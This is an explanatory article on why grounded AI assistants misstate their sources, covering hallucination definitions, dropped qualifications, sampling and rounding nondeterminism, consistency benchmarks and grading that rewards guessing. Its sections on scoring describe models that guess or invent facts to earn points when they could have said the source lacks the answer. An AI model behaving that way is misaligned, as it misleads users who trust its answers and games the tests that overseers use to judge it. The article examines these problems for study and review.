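# Why AI assistants misreport the sources they are given, and what that means for human review

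## How can an answer based on a source still be wrong?

An AI assistant is a product that people use to answer questions, summarise documents and draft text. It is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. Many assistants now work in a grounded setting, where the model receives documents, search results or records with the question and must answer from them. Microsoft's Copilot does this with an office worker's emails and files, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, do it with web pages.

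Grounding gives the model facts that may not have been in its training data, and it gives the user a source to check the answer against. It does not guarantee that the answer matches the source or that the source is right. In *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*, Microsoft says that grounding improves accuracy, but it also tells users to review the sources and confirm critical details before acting on an answer.

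### From question to answer

To answer a question, an assistant may use a file or passage the user provides, or it may search a company's files, a database or the web itself, which is known as retrieval. Google tells website owners that its AI features draw on its ordinary search index and that the model turns one question into several. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might include "best herbicides for lawns". The answer may therefore rest on pages that match a question the user never typed.

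The assistant puts the question, the passages and any standing instructions into the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account when it writes. Microsoft calls the result a grounded prompt. The model cannot use a passage that retrieval missed unless the assistant searches again. Microsoft warns that Copilot may give a more general answer if retrieval finds nothing relevant.

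The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The source influences those probabilities through a mechanism called self-attention. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes self-attention as a process in which each token weights and combines information from other tokens in the input.

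What a model learned in training influences its answer, as well as the source it is given. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source is about the Paris 2024 Olympics, but the model's learned knowledge favours "Tokyo". Either word makes a fluent sentence. The model writes one token at a time, and nothing in that process compares the finished sentence with the source, so a developer who wants that comparison has to add it as a separate step.

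### Faithful is not the same as accurate

An answer is faithful if the source supports it and accurate if it is true. A faithful answer can still be inaccurate, because the source itself may be wrong, and an answer can be accurate even if the source doesn't contain it. An answer can also be neither faithful nor accurate.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) shows several early models' one-sentence summaries of a BBC article. The article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, had won his party's vote to run for mayor of London. One model wrote that Goldsmith "has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which is accurate and faithful to the article. Another placed the election in 2016. That year is accurate but unfaithful, because the article doesn't mention it. The BBC's own one-sentence summary also added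 the year. A third model wrote about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", who is not in the article and does not exist.

An answer that is faithful to its source can be inaccurate only if the source is inaccurate, for example because it is outdated. For four decades, US courts deferred to federal agencies under a precedent known as *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. If an assistant is given a legal guide from 2020 and reports that the courts still defer, it will misinform the user even though it has reproduced the guide correctly.

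In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of this kind in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They tested whether models that could already give the current answer would still give it after receiving a document that supported the old one. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model stopped giving 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Those tests used only about fifty questions per model, but stronger models can fail too. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 stopped giving 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after receiving one outdated document.

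The open models in the study followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, much as a developer would want, but they were bad at judging whether a source still applied. In a further test of 50 reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date at which the model had to answer. Changing the date alone made little difference. If the prompt specified when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases.

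An answer can also be wrong because its source is false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

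Whether an answer should be faithful to its source or accurate about the world depends on the task. A lawyer who asks what is in a contract wants a faithful answer, even if one of the clauses turns out to be unenforceable. A patient who asks whether a treatment works wants an accurate one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two standards conflict. A passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that an error, and a researcher on general question answering might not. The paper argues that anyone who measures errors should first settle what counts as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

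### Hallucination, intrinsic and extrinsic

Researchers usually call a faulty answer a "hallucination", but they define the term differently. According to Liu and colleagues, it first described machine translations unrelated to the original text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source did not support, even if it was true, and many authors now use it for fluent text that is false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps close to the older sense, defining it as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes any content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated. Zhang and colleagues separate a "faithfulness hallucination", an error relative to the context, from a "factuality hallucination", an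 error about the world.

Ji and colleagues also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the source dates US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. Their example is a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, added to a summary of an article that never mentions China. Such additions may be true, but in the older systems that Maynez and colleagues studied, more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

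These definitions also vary between papers. Maynez and colleagues count any misuse of the source's own material as an intrinsic hallucination, whether or not it contradicts the source. For example, one of their models called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". They class this error as intrinsic because the model recombined terms from the source article. But the article does not establish whether Khan had ever held the office, so the error looks extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' wording.

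In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the definitions again, although Ziwei Ji is also an author of the 2022 paper. They use "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the input, by contradiction or by unsupported addition. A detail that a model adds to a summary can thus be extrinsic under the 2022 definitions and intrinsic under the 2025 ones. Some wrong answers no longer count as hallucinations. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent Summer Olympics, Bang and colleagues call the answer a failure of factuality, since it agrees with the training data. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also argues that the choice of definition affects what benchmarks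 measure.

### Three errors, and one that a check can miss

For a person comparing an answer with its source, it is more useful to sort errors by what happened to the claim.

- An invented fact is a specific claim that the source does not contain and that does not follow from it. It may contradict the source or merely add to it.
- An overstatement is a claim broader or more certain than the source's own. "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, as Liu and colleagues point out, even though every name and number in them may be the same.
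- A missing qualification is a condition, exception or doubt in the source whose absence from the answer misleads the reader. Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless.

Take this paragraph about a trial of an imaginary drug, velarin:

> Researchers at one hospital gave 48 adults with chronic migraine either velarin or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on velarin averaged two fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo. The benefit appeared only in patients taking no other preventive medicine. Three patients on velarin stopped because of dizziness. The researchers called the result preliminary.

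Here are a correct summary and three that contain one error each.

| Version | Summary |
|---|---|
| Correct | In a preliminary 12-week trial of 48 adults with chronic migraine, patients on velarin had on average two fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo. Only those taking no other preventive medicine benefited, and three patients on velarin stopped because of dizziness. |
| Invented fact | In a preliminary 12-week trial of 48 adults with chronic migraine, aged 18 to 65, patients on velarin had on average two fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo. Only those taking no other preventive medicine benefited, and three patients on velarin stopped because of dizziness. |
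| Overstatement | A 12-week trial of 48 adults with chronic migraine proved that velarin works. Patients on it had on average two fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo. Only those taking no other preventive medicine benefited, and three patients on velarin stopped because of dizziness. |
| Missing qualification | In a preliminary 12-week trial of 48 adults with chronic migraine, patients on velarin had on average two fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo. Three patients on velarin stopped because of dizziness. |

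The age range is easy to believe because trial reports usually include one. The missing qualification could do more harm, because a patient who already takes a preventive medicine would read that summary as good news, when the trial found no benefit for such patients.

A common way to check an answer is to split it into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can test separately. Min and colleagues (2023) built a widely used measure on this idea in *FActScore*. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes the two steps as extracting the claims from the answer and then verifying each against a chosen source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports.

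The correct velarin summary contains six claims: the result was preliminary, the trial lasted 12 weeks, it involved 48 adults with chronic migraine, patients on the drug had two fewer headache days, only some patients benefited, and three stopped. The source supports all six, so the summary scores 6/6. The summary with the invented age range scores 6/7. The one with the overstatement scores 5/6, provided that the extraction step keeps the word "proved". The one with the missing qualification has five claims, all supported by the source, so it also gets a perfect score, 5/5.

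The formula does not account for facts the answer left out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise it by writing fewer facts. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that omissions are hard to detect because, unlike invented facts, they leave no text to inspect. The checker has to start from the source and see whether the summary kept each fact that matters. Somebody has to decide which facts those are, and Karkehabadi and colleagues leave that decision outside their method.

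In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, missing background and conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading cases in the test set. A language model assigned the causes from a list that human experts had drawn up. The figure covers only previews already judged misleading, so it doesn't show how often assistants make this error. Restoring the missing condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

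### Where an error can enter

Some errors are already in the source. If the velarin researchers withdraw their result but the old paper stays online, even an accurate summary of that paper will mislead readers.

Retrieval may then select the wrong text. A search might return a press release that never mentions who benefited, or an old guideline alongside its replacement, leaving the language model to determine which one to use. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for the effects of outdated information, found that retrieval models good at finding relevant documents also had hit rates above 50% for outdated ones.

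Errors of reading occur when the right passage is in the context window and the model misrepresents it. In some bad machine translations, the model more or less skips a sentence. When summarizing, though, a model can attend to the right words and still distort what they mean, as Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) point out in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*. Their detector, which uses only data on where the model's attention goes, reached about 57% balanced accuracy on news summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

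When the model writes its answer, it may follow its learned knowledge instead of the source, writing "Tokyo" where the source has "Paris", or replace a cautious word with a stronger one. Reading and writing are not fully separate steps, because the model draws on the source again for every token it produces. A user who sees only the finished answer usually cannot tell whether the error came from reading or writing.

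The last stage is the user's own reading. Someone in a hurry may read the correct velarin summary and remember only that the drug works. Users can check an answer by following its links to sources, but Germain says that people no longer click on them as they did with ordinary search results, and that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information. If the answer leaves out a qualification, even a user who opens the right page has to notice it there without any sign in the answer that it exists.

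## Why can the same question get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next?

An assistant's answer to a question can change because the model picks its words partly at random, because the computers that run it round numbers differently from one moment to the next, or because someone has updated the model or the web pages it searches. These causes explain why two answers differ but not why one of them is wrong, since an assistant that gave every user the same answer could still be wrong.

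### From scores to words

The probability that a model gives each token starts out as a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

> pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The exponential function, exp, makes every value positive, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much of the probability goes to the highest-scoring tokens.

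Suppose an assistant summarising the velarin trial has written "The drug", and its only options for the next token are "may reduce", "reduces" and "eliminates", with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and -1.0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 4.48 and 0.37, which add up to 12.24. Dividing each by the total gives a probability of 60% for "may reduce", 37% for "reduces" and 3% for "eliminates".

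At a temperature of 0.5, the formula doubles every score before taking the exponential, so the gaps between the options widen. "May reduce" rises to 73%, "reduces" falls to 27% and "eliminates" falls to 0.2%. A temperature of 2 narrows the gaps, giving about 50%, 39% and 11%.

The software then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, in a step called sampling. The velarin researchers described their result as preliminary, so "may reduce" is faithful to the source and "reduces" overstates it. If 100 people gave the same model the same source and the same request for a summary at temperature 1, about 60 would get the cautious wording, 37 would read that the drug reduces headaches, and three would read that it eliminates them.

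The choice also affects everything that follows, because the model treats the chosen token as part of the text it is continuing. After "The drug may reduce", a likely continuation is "headaches, but the trial was small". After "The drug eliminates", a sentence about lasting relief is more likely than one about two fewer headache days a month. The model cannot go back and change the verb, so it can only correct the claim by writing more, and a confident opening makes a correction less likely.

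Longer answers contain more of these choices. If a summary required ten of them, each with an independent 95% chance of being faithful, the whole summary would be faithful only about 60% of the time.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A developer who wants the same answer every time can set the temperature to 0. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw. It takes the token with the highest score instead, so in theory the output never varies.

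The same prompt can get different answers even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the model was giving the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

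The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a machine that kept only three digits would store 1,253.4 as 1,250. The order in which numbers are added affects how much is lost. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0 because the 0.1 was rounded away in the first step, but it returns 0.1 if the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in thousands of shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

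A model's scores come from very large numbers of such sums. Adding the numbers in a different order can therefore shift a score slightly, and if two tokens are almost tied, that shift can change which one scores higher.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations that produce a model's answer do not depend on which of a graphics chip's many parallel processors finishes first. The processors' unpredictable timing is nevertheless a common explanation for why the order changes when the question hasn't. When the researchers repeated one matrix multiplication, a basic operation in language models, 1,000 times on the same data, they got exactly the same result each time.

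They traced the variation to the number of other people using the service. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is when the request arrives. The number of other requests can therefore alter the rounding, though their text does not enter the answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used program for running models, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

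A model's responses can also change with the number or version of the graphics chips it runs on, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the working and affect whether the final answer is right.

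Providers can prevent the variation caused by batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they lengthened a run from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS has since built a deterministic mode on this work.

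Identical answers help anyone who needs to reproduce a result, for example to investigate a complaint, but they aren't more accurate. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were right, since Queens is part of New York City. The fix would have repeated a wrong birthplace just as reliably.

### Changes to the model and its sources

Besides sampling and rounding, answers can change because providers replace their models, sometimes without changing the name. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions. Before the testing, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models used to write the test, and was answering requests for it with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

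Search results change too. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published articles debunking them, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Several models identified a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all of them answered correctly after the fact check appeared.

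New evidence did not always help. Two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission, while Grok and another Gemini model used the fact check to correct their answers. Grok also withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer said he was not the mayor.

The answers could also have changed by chance, so the best evidence that new pages made the difference comes from the cases in which a chatbot cited the fact check. The count of 39 errors may not apply to the products most people use. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and Google said that the Gemini models were out of date. Google also said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers consistently debunked them.

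An answer can also go from right to wrong without changing at all, if the facts change and the assistant repeats the old ones.

### Are answers wrong because they are probabilistic?

People often say that AI models make mistakes because their output is probabilistic. One way to test this is to swap the first two scores in the velarin example, so that "reduces" has 2.0 and "may reduce" has 1.5. The source hasn't changed, so "may reduce" is still the faithful wording. The table gives the share of answers that would use it.

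| Temperature | Original scores | Swapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 60% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0 removes the error with the original scores, but with the swapped scores, every user then reads the false claim that the drug reduces headaches. At higher temperatures, some users see the faithful wording only because of the random draw. Randomness explains why the answers vary, but the error with the swapped scores occurs because the wrong word has the higher probability.

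The common claim is partly right. When the best option has the highest score, sampling produces mistakes that always taking the top token would avoid. With the original scores, this happens in about 40 out of 100 answers at temperature 1, but the risk depends on the probabilities. If "may reduce" had scored 10 instead of 2.0, sampling at the same temperature would pick one of the other two options in about 2 out of 10,000 answers.

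Those probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, given the text so far and what the model learned in training, not whether a statement is true. In the Feynman experiment, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" must have had almost equal scores, since a rounding difference was enough to reverse their order. Both were true, but softmax makes the probabilities add up to 100%, so each phrase's share left less for the other. A false phrase can get the highest probability if it is common in similar text, or if training has rewarded the model for guessing.

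Likely text is often true because much of what people write is true, and a source in the context window usually makes its own wording more likely. But if "reduces" is still the most likely next word after the model has processed a cautiously worded paper, the softmax formula will not correct it.

### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact has since turned its trial into a regular benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

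The staff used five criteria. Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly, and transparency covers sources and admitting uncertainty. Timeliness is whether the information is current. Civic responsibility includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is asked in different ways.

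The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outsiders who question a chatbot daily can tell that an answer changed, but not whether the cause was sampling, a model update or a new search result.

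Other weaknesses had little to do with variation. Some chatbots presented old information as current. Where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several gave a single answer for the whole UK without mentioning the differences. A chatbot could give that answer every day for ten weeks and do well on consistency while misleading readers in three of the four nations.

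### Right once or right every time

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, measured consistency more directly. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that test the same skill but may have different answers. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each model, without search or other tools, and used the results to estimate how often a model would be right on every try.

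The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row, their average fell to 86%. Most of that drop comes from differences between the prompts in a family, because the same models still scored 94% to 98% when they had to answer a single prompt correctly four times in a row.

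We can also use the figures to calculate how often asking again would produce a different result. The table divides four tries at the same prompt into three outcomes for some of the models.

| Model | Right every time | Sometimes right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

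Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely does this, and if it fails a prompt once, it usually fails it every time, so a user who asks again to check an answer will usually see the same mistake instead of detecting it. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on the 16-answer test to prompts that a model never got right and half to variation between runs.

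A simple calculation also suggests that the best models' errors are concentrated in particular prompts. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. If 3% of prompts, scattered at random, failed on every try, it would pass about 89% of families. The actual average is 86%, much closer to the second figure.

Models from different companies also tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three produced 11 in total. Independent random failures would not concentrate on one prompt like this.

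The effort setting, which controls how much an assistant reasons before answering, can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35% of families at low effort and 68% at maximum effort, but the setting made almost no difference for Gemini 4 Neon. A provider that lowered the default effort to save money could therefore make some assistants less reliable without changing the model.

These percentages don't measure how often models make errors in summaries or document searches. The researchers deliberately kept prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People answered 91% of the original prompts correctly without a calculator or other tools. On text-only families, the nine best models passed between 83% and 97%.

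One kind of mistake bears directly on how models handle a source. An AI judge classified about 8% of the wrong answers as cases where the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that mattered. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even when the riddle's key condition has been changed.

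## Why do models guess when the source does not contain the answer?

If a user gives an assistant the paragraph about velarin and asks how old the patients were, the only faithful reply is that the paragraph doesn't give their ages. Researchers call this abstaining. An assistant that replies "18 to 65" is guessing. Models guess partly because of how they learn from text, and partly because developers often grade them in a way that rewards lucky guesses but gives no credit for abstaining.

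### How correct training text can still lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of both causes. They begin by asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knows. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text and becomes what is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, for example by rewarding good answers. The first half of the paper concerns base models and assumes that every statement in the training text is true. Real training text contains mistakes, which may push error rates higher.

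Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A program must label each statement in a mixture as valid or an error. Half are true statements from the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can do this, because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of plausible errors.

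The two tasks are linked by an inequality:

> err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model writes an error.
- err_IIV is the share of statements that the same model labels wrongly in the Is-It-Valid task.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures how well calibrated the model is at the threshold. It is the gap between the share of the model's own output that scores above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

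The inequality comes from adding two kinds of wrong label, each covering half of the test. When the model labels a false statement valid, it has given that statement a probability above the threshold, so it will write it more often than a random pick would. When it labels true statements errors, it has given each of them a low probability. But a calibrated model gives low-probability statements, as a group, about as much probability as they have in the training text. The true ones can account for very little of that total, at most |V|/|E|, so most of it goes to false ones.

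Suppose a base model has learned nothing about the birthdays of a group of people. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. The model can only spread its probability evenly, which gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold. It therefore labels every date an error and gets half the test wrong. With δ at zero, the inequality means its error rate is at least 100% − 0.3%, or 99.7%, which is how often a random date would be wrong.

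δ is usually small after pretraining, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its text. If δ were large, the model could improve the match by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training would tend to make that change. None of this depends on the model writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to the attempt to match the distribution of the text.

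### Facts that appear once

Base models can give many birthdays correctly. Einstein's appears many times in the training text, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

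The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a missing one from the others.

The full result subtracts some corrections from that 20%. With N training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

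> err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of examples whose fact appears once and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays and 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a share of 20% gives a minimum of about 18%, less δ. With one million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to the limit, so the bound is not much lower than it could be.

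Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that AI will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite their work as proof of it. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but its output would no longer match the distribution of ordinary text, so δ would be large. The minimum error rate applies to base models that are well calibrated in this sense, and post-training can change their calibration. In tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

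### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training removes some errors, such as common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

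OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows this effect in its results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access. The older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it gave no answer to about half the questions. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

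Kalai and colleagues propose stating in a test's instructions how confident a model should be before it answers. If that threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right would score, on average,

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3, or −1, on average, so the model does better to abstain.

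| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 50% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and earlier tests of hallucination did too. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. They also want this rule in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, since a separate hallucination test does little to discourage guessing if all the others reward it. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, but they consider that impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user.

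The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how much of the guessing in current assistants comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues did not test this by training the same model under both rules.

### What changes when there is a source

The result about rare facts applies to facts a model has to recall. If the source gives the birthday, the model can copy it, though models also make errors even when the source contains the answer. If the source doesn't give it, the model has only what it learned in training, which may include nothing relevant to a private contract or a patient's notes. The bound doesn't give an error rate for this case, because a post-trained assistant can decline to answer.

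Models have an incentive to guess whether or not they are given a source. As Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. A test could avoid this by including questions that the source can't answer and marking "not in the source" as correct.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do with such questions. It calls a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. A later article by two of the researchers, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "page not found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one about mistyped addresses and deleted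 pages is on the right topic but insufficient. The velarin paragraph is also insufficient for a question about the patients' ages, although a search engine would rightly rank it as relevant.

The researchers labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand and found 52 in which the text did not contain enough information to answer the question. They then gave the pairs to five models from 2024. These are the results for those 52 pairs.

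| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Every model abstained at least half the time, but even the best model gave a wrong answer to about one question in seven. With 52 questions, each is worth about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models may do better or worse.

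In a larger comparison, Joren and colleagues used about 1,450 questions from three existing benchmarks. They used a Gemini model, which had agreed with human labels 93% of the time, to classify which texts were sufficient. The models abstained less when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Developers want some of that drop, since documents let a model answer questions it could not answer before. But wrong answers can also become more common. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient text, which may also be harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase.

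### Right answers from insufficient text

On the larger benchmarks, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions even when the text was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by luck. For others, the model found part of the answer in the text and filled in the rest from what it had already learned. If developers blocked every answer for which the text is insufficient, users would lose some accurate answers, but those answers go beyond the source and look just like the wrong ones.

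Joren and colleagues tried a less drastic filter. It combines the judgement about the text with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and withholds the answer if the combined score is too low. Among the answers the model still gave, the share that were correct rose by 2 to 10%. The developer can set a stricter cut-off for medical questions than for creative writing, but a stricter cut-off means fewer answers.

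Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers retrained a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the text was insufficient. On one benchmark, the share of questions on which the model abstained fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after retraining, and the share it answered wrongly rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Retraining with no "I don't know" examples eliminated abstention altogether, so the examples had some effect, but too little to offset what the model learned from the 1,600 questions with answers.

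Another option is to look for more text. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, June 2026) describes a Google system that breaks a question into parts and keeps searching for enough text before it answers. That helps if the answer is somewhere in the collection. If nobody recorded the ages of the velarin patients, the system still has to abstain.

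### Familiar names

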